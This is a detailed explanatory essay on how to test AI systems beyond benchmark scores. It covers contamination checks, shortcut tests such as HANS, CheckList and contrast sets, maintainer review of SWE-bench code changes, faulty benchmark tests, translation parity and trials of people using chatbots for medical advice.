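Most testers cannot see a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried three methods on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

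The researchers first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that the flagged questions are online, but not that any model trained on them. The researchers also estimated that contamination adds 3.0 to 5.4 points to accuracy, depending on the subject area. They didn't measure this effect directly, but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

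For the second test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways, once with different wording and once describing the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect version, but GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the reworded version and DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.1.

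Reddy M and Karmakar take the average drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. But they don't report checking whether the new versions were correct and equally difficult, and they give the average drop on indirect questions as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. They also argue that the drops were largest in the most contaminated subjects. The largest drops were in law and ethics, but the web search had found the least contamination in the humanities, where they place ethics.

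In the third experiment, the models had to fill in a hidden word from a question or a hidden wrong answer option. The researchers flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised, on the assumption that a model without prior exposure would almost never succeed. That assumption is doubtful, since a reader can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. DeepSeek-R1 never matched a hidden word or option exactly but partly matched 76.6% of the options, which the paper calls "distributed memorization". A fault in how the researchers extracted the model's answers seems at least as likely, because DeepSeek-R1 also got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

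It is better to compare a model's success rate on public benchmarks with its rate on questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the hidden-option test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much more often on public benchmarks than on newly generated questions, which suggests they had been exposed to the public ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so only the amount by which the public rate exceeds the new-question rate is evidence of memorisation.

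A drop in score after rewording shows that a model is sensitive to wording, but the cause may be memorisation, faulty rewrites or a more general weakness with unusual phrasing. A steady score does not rule out memorisation. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) deliberately trained models on paraphrased GSM8K test questions with the same numbers and answers. These models never saw the original wording, so changing it should not lower their scores. Testers can get stronger evidence by also rewording a matched set of new questions. If the drop is clearly larger on the public questions, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

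### Predicting the answer from half of the input

A partial-input test looks for shortcuts by removing information that a system should need. The best-known example is from natural language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). For the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

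Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI examples and about 53% of MultiNLI examples. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time.

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A crowd worker, asked to contradict it, wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Nobody can tell whether this is false without the premise, but workers often contradicted a premise by adding a negation, so the word "not" is a good clue to the label. In the neutral hypothesis, the woman sells sticks "to help provide for her family", and such statements of purpose are typical of neutral hypotheses. The workers may have picked up this habit from their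 instructions, which gave an example of a neutral hypothesis in which puppies run "to catch a stick".

The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

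A good score on partial input proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a system given the full input uses it. To test for this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their partial-input classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three systems given the full input scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. That system probably relied on the shortcut to some extent, although 72.7% is still far better than guessing among three labels, and the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

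### HANS, a test on which the shortcut fails

Removing the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that uses both the premise and the hypothesis. A system might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It can learn this rule from the MultiNLI training data, where 2,158 examples fit the rule and 261 contradict it.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect whether models use this rule or two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. One pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the rule gives "entailment". The right answer is "non-entailment", because the actor paid the doctor.

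Four systems trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the test when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, but got 0% on items where the two sentences differed only in having the subject and object swapped.

Some of the sentences are difficult for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), while the systems failed almost entirely on one of the two answers. This imbalance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low average would be. Most of the systems did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues retrained them with similar examples added, so the main cause was probably the training data rather than the systems' design.

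### CheckList's three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general procedure than HANS, which tests a particular suspicion about one task. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, often generated from a template such as "I didn't love the food."
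- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make it more favourable.

The last two can use real messages that nobody has labelled, because they only compare a system's answers before and after the change.

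In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not be negative | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
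| Changing a place name should have no effect | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Swapping two neighbouring letters should have no effect | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase should not raise the rating | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the table does not describe typical performance. It does show that a model with a high average score can still fail often on particular kinds of sentence. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but they failed 74.0% and 30.2% of tests with sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

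The procedure also helped people who already tested their systems thoroughly. The Microsoft team behind the sentiment system spent about five hours on it and found many faults they had not known about. In an experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a system that detects duplicate questions. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and templates found an average of 6.2 faults they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without guidance.

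### Contrast sets

An invariance test can catch a system that overreacts to an irrelevant change, but a system that ignores a relevant change will pass because it keeps its answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets to catch the second kind of system. To build one, experts take an existing test item and make small edits that usually change the right answer.

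In one dataset, systems must identify which of two events happened first. In one original sentence, Colonel Collins followed a normal career progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The edited version replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order of events but leaves the other words unchanged. A system that relies on those other words will probably give the old answer.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading system of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers also reported consistency, the share of sets in which a system gets the original and every edited version right. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a paragraph, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 and consistency was 39.0%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% and consistency was 77.8%.

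The edited items might be harder, so the researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, with none of them answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4, 1.2, 3.0 and 6.8 points. The largest human drop was on Quoref, a test of what pronouns and names refer to, where the system lost 15.1 points. Greater difficulty may therefore explain almost half of the system's drop on Quoref, but very little of its drop on film reviews.

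For most of the datasets, an expert would need 17 to 50 hours to produce 1,000 edited items. Failure on these items shows that a system has not mastered the task, but success is weaker evidence of mastery because no set of edits covers every possibility. Gardner and colleagues note that ordinary test sets share this limit.

### How often users meet these failures

A targeted test shows that a failure exists, but not how often it affects real use. If a system always misreads a construction that occurs in one message in 200, fixing the failure raises accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) similarly object that test items people write to defeat a particular model, as on the platform Dynabench, may give too much weight to rare events and to the few weaknesses the writers notice.

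CheckList's results partly support the objection. BERT scored 91.5% on the benchmark's negated sentences, so probably few of them were of the kind it failed. A failure rate on template sentences should therefore never be treated as an error rate in deployment.

Targeted tests are meant to supplement a test on real inputs, and some of them also use real inputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues added a random link or username to real tweets about airlines, Amazon's system classified 24.8% of them differently, and links and usernames are common in tweets. To estimate how often another failure occurs in use, a tester can measure how often the construction that triggers it appears in a sample of users' messages, then multiply that frequency by the failure rate on those messages.

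Rare failures can also be serious if they always affect the same people. A BERT system with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD read short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who was a doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but with the roles reversed it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. An employer or hospital would want to know about this even if such sentences were rare in its documents.

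### Which weaknesses persist in current models

Contamination has persisted into 2026, although its extent varies greatly between models. Current coding agents also appear to have trouble with small changes to familiar tasks. Lo and Lo's benchmark MaxxBench works much like a contrast set. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks and updates the hidden tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pass rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

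These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are consistent with overfitting to the original tasks. But the comparison includes no human baseline, so some of the difference may come from the changed tasks being harder. Both agents still completed most of the changed tasks, which they could not have done by repeating memorised solutions.

The evidence on simple language failures comes from HANS and CheckList, which tested systems from 2019 and 2020. Their failure rates should not be applied to current models, which are far more capable. CheckList needs only a system's inputs and outputs, and its software is public, so a buyer worried about how a product handles negation or names can run the same tests on the current version.

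## Comparing automatic scoring with expert acceptance

Fresh inputs and targeted tests still depend on the benchmark's scoring rule, which may pass work that the people who need it would reject, or fail work they would accept. A tester can measure how often each happens by having those people judge the same outputs.

1. Take a random sample of outputs that the automatic scorer passed, and a smaller sample of outputs that it failed.
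2. Ask the people who would accept or reject such work in practice to judge them and give reasons. For code, these are a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into it. For a customer-service agent, they are its customers.
3. Mix in human work that such people have already accepted, and hide where each item came from.
4. Compare the acceptance rate for the system's work with the rate for the human work, and report a margin of error.

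Having experts judge human work as well shows how inconsistent their judgments are. Experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so a system whose work they often reject may still be no worse than a person.

Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the code keeps reviewers' opinions about AI out of their verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting suspected AI code ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a code change. Respondents cared more about whether somebody could explain the change, had checked it and would maintain it. A blind review hides that information too, so it is a better measure of the code than of what a real project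 would decide.

### METR's review by software maintainers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies this procedure to coding agents in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a code change submitted for review, and merging it means accepting it into the project.

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from twelve public Python projects. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), an agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair. The scorer then runs tests on the agent's code change. Some failed because of the problem and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

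METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI code changes, written by GPT-5 and four Claude models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covers the 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but METR did not tell them which.

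Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, but on average they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement with the original decision was probably about finishing touches. Seeing several solutions to the same task could have made maintainers harsher or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of either.

### Normalising by the human acceptance rate

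METR corrects for the judges' strictness with a division:

normalised rate = acceptance rate for the system's work / acceptance rate for human work

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its normalised rate is 34/68, or 50%. This means maintainers accept the model's changes half as often as human changes that the same projects had already merged. Normalising doesn't alter the test scores, because all the human changes pass the tests and the divisor is therefore 100%.

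Normalising therefore raises the acceptance rate but not the test score, which narrows the gap between them. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above their normalised ones. These differences imply an average raw acceptance rate of about 22.7%, because dividing it by 0.68 must raise it by 34.9 − 24.2, or 10.7 points.

| | Raw | Divided by the human rate |
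|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% (÷ 1.00) |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 33.4% (÷ 0.68) |
| Difference | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

These rates cover all attempts and count every change that failed the tests as rejected. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that passed, which is 58% of the human rate. After adjusting for the human rate, about 42% of the passing changes would not have been merged, which METR describes as "roughly half".

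The 68% human rate comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. The normalised difference would be about 16 points if the human rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. A gap remains in either case, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers wrongly refuse the same share of good work whoever wrote it. That may not hold here, because some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and METR concedes that they may have guessed from the style which changes came from AI. If maintainers sometimes accept work that they should refuse, the share of AI changes that they should accept is lower than the normalised rate.

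### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes: (1) the change did not solve the problem or had bugs, (2) it broke code elsewhere in the project, or (3) it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should ideally have caught the first two kinds of failure, but tests mostly can't measure the third.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

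A more lenient standard reduces the gap without closing it. METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The raw difference between the test scores and the maintainers' judgments was then 23.8 points instead of 34.9.

The set-up favoured the agents in two ways. METR removed leftover debugging files from their work and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require. The set-up also put the agents at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, whereas human developers usually do. Reviewers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a submitted change. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would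 fix many of the problems. It does suggest that the gap makes it less surprising that AI tools slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 trial.

METR's data also seem to show acceptance rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this result is weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend was reversed. The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted the acceptance data, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year, but five models and three projects are too few to support that conclusion. The gap between test scores and acceptance is much better supported, since it appeared in all three projects,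 at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Automatic scoring can also be too strict. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks. A valid solution had failed the tests in only one of the 27 tasks. But METR did not choose these changes at random, and with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19%.

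OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, but it later found that many faults remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

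One task asks for a diagram tool to use the type labels in a program. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three problems. Its description covers only one, but its tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and some of the other 362 may also be faulty. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of all tasks were flawed, after inspecting 40 that none of five leading systems could solve. METR's low figure is consistent with the audit, because an agent can also write a bad solution to a task with faulty tests.

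Faulty tests can also reward contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model without this information could have solved the stated problem and still failed the tests.

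OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable.

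The engineers found that weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks, because only 70% of the tasks are sound. Adding points to make up for unfair tests would make such a score less accurate, so a tester has to inspect passes and failures separately.

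### Evidence on newer models

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Later evidence uses other methods. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, turned maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a code change. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

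In one task, a program must print all its warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new destination, and this solution does not meet the maintainer's requirements. FrontierCode also tries to avoid unfair failures by having a language model adapt the tests to the names an agent chose.

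Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements than the previous version. The eight models listed scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Small differences between models on one benchmark can thus become large when the tasks and standards are harder. These scores can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, because no maintainer reviews the finished code in FrontierCode and a language model grades some of the requirements.

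Current models also fall short of expert standards outside programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work regularly done by staff at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. Hong (2026) describes a further test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

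In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) reports that AI fixes used to be wrong or superficial, but over the past year have been "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". De Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a software library for building command-line windows, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the code changes submitted to it. These are one maintainer's impressions, formed without blinding or a human baseline.

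Public records of merged and rejected changes would be easier to gather, but they are hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected code changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. Counting every rejection as a failure would therefore make agents look much worse than they are.

Experts can also accept work that fails. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged code changes that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 achieved the required gain, and nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. The researchers were able to run the accompanying tests on the old code for 28 of the changes. In 17 of those cases the old code passed too, so the tests could not have shown that the change worked. Where a result can be measured directly, as speed can, testers should measure it as well as ask experts.

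### Translation judged by sentence and by document

Expert verdicts also depend on how much of the text the experts see. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from the professionals' scores.

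In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim that Microsoft's system translated as well as a person. They showed professional translators pairs of translations, one by the system and one by a person, and asked which was better. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. They preferred the English of the human version in both cases.

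Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one article, the system translated the name of a WeChat service differently from one sentence to the next. Each translation might be acceptable on its own, but a reader of the whole article could think they referred to different services.

The new study also used different raters and texts from Microsoft's, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of context. The new study's own comparison of sentences with documents isolates that effect much better. The choice of texts also mattered. Part of the original test set was English news that people had translated into Chinese, and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) found that the system did not reach parity on text first written in Chinese.

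Document context has since become part of the field's main yearly comparison, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 the organisers compared large language models with specialised translation systems, giving both whole documents of several paragraphs to translate. For most of the language pairs that people judged, professional annotators marked the errors in the translations. The organisers also selected harder texts and subtitled their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

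## Testing the system together with its users

Expert review and tests on fresh inputs assess what a system produces on its own, but much real use depends on how a person and a system work together. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe it, the chatbot has to interpret the description, and the person has to act on the right part of the reply. Any of these steps can fail, even if the chatbot would name the cause correctly from a doctor's written summary.

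Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark item usually includes the results of such questioning, so it does not test whether a chatbot would have obtained them.

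A tester needs three results on the same tasks: the system alone, people using the system, and people using whatever they would otherwise use. Comparing the first two shows how much of the system's ability is lost when people use it. Comparing the last two shows whether the system helps at all.

### A trial of medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions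 they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models.

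| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

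The drop of 60 percentage points in naming conditions probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it contained one relevant condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists were more likely to count as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model given the same question can easily name more. The question about the course of action had a single right answer, and the drop there was much smaller, at 12 points or slightly more. The models alone chose the wrong course of action in over 40% of cases, so better communication with users could not have made them reliable on that question.

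On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their trial supports this for identifying medical conditions, but they detected no difference in how well people decided what to do.

### Where the right answer got lost

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. That is about 26 points below the 94.9% the models achieved when given the full scenario. The rate for participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

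To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

Some of the failures came from the models. In two conversations the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others it wrote mainly about a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most serious case, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

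The second loss arose because the models offered several suggestions and participants could not tell which were right. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some participants relied on the model's manner, including one who explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

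### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A trial of this size is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted its results. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% a human candidate needs to pass, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

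Some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), so chance could hide a modest correlation. But chance cannot explain differences of 60 points in several cases.

For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with a user simulator, GPT-4o told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Both figures are well above those for real participants. The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none.

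The simulator's scores were too high, and they also gave little indication of which scenarios people found difficult. When the simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants using the same model did only 2 to 3.3 points better at choosing a course of action, and no better at naming conditions. These estimates come from ten scenarios per model and have wide margins of error, but even the upper ends are below 6.5 points.

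### Whether the result holds for current models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The participants were also only playing patients. Unlike real patients, they had a written account of their symptoms, but they had never felt those symptoms and had no reason to be frightened. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

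The closest thing to a replication with a newer model is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants. According to its registration, the trial randomly assigned laypeople to use either DeepSeek or a search engine, then compared their decisions with their first guesses, the model's decisions on its own and doctors' decisions. The trial finished in July 2025, but no published results seem to be available. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting participants for a trial comparing a standard chatbot with a structured one meant to reduce both incomplete descriptions and misread advice.

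Most other evidence on newer models comes from testing the models without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best was right 78% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the intended level of urgency in 77.3% of its answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. These cases differ from Bean and colleagues' scenarios, so the percentages do not measure progress since 2024, but they show that current models still make some mistakes about urgency even when tested without users.

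ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, gave worse results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and that most of the changes were towards less urgent care. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the format of the test, so 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often the product misjudges real emergencies.

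Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would improve users' results or only raise the models' own scores.

### Medical students who did much better with a model

A trial in Germany had nearly the opposite result with the same model, GPT-4o. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 medical students three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use ChatGPT as well as other sources, and the rest could use anything except a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% in the control group.

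The model alone was right in 71.6% of cases, so the students with access to it also did better than the model. Counts worked out from the published percentages show where this advantage came from:

| Correct first diagnosis | Students with the model | Control group | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 18 of 34 | 19 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| The other two cases together | 61 of 68 | 14 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
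| All three | 79 of 102 | 33 of 102 | 73 of 102 |

The students beat the model only on the rheumatoid arthritis case, and they would have done better on that case without it. Before they used the model, 25 of the 34 had the right diagnosis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, although the patient was 20. Only one student had chosen this diagnosis beforehand, but 13 chose it afterwards. Two students asked about the age limit for the disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

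On the other two cases, the model was almost always right, and the students adopted its answer far more often than participants in the British trial did. Across all three cases, students rejected a correct first suggestion and ended up wrong only 8 times out of 73.

Roemer and colleagues think their procedure explains much of the contrast with the British trial. Each student had to enter a prepared prompt and the complete case, and repeat the step if anything was missing. This removed the first loss that Bean and colleagues found. The prompt also asked for five diagnoses, with a likelihood and a short explanation for each, so the students knew which one the model rated most likely.

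The trials differed in other ways too. The students had studied medicine for at least two years, and many came from seminars on digital medicine. Those with the model had already attempted each case without it, and they spent 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. One of the diseases was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels that nobody in the control group identified, which left a lot of room for a model to improve the results. The cases came from public teaching material, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. There were only three cases, so a different selection could have changed the overall result considerably.

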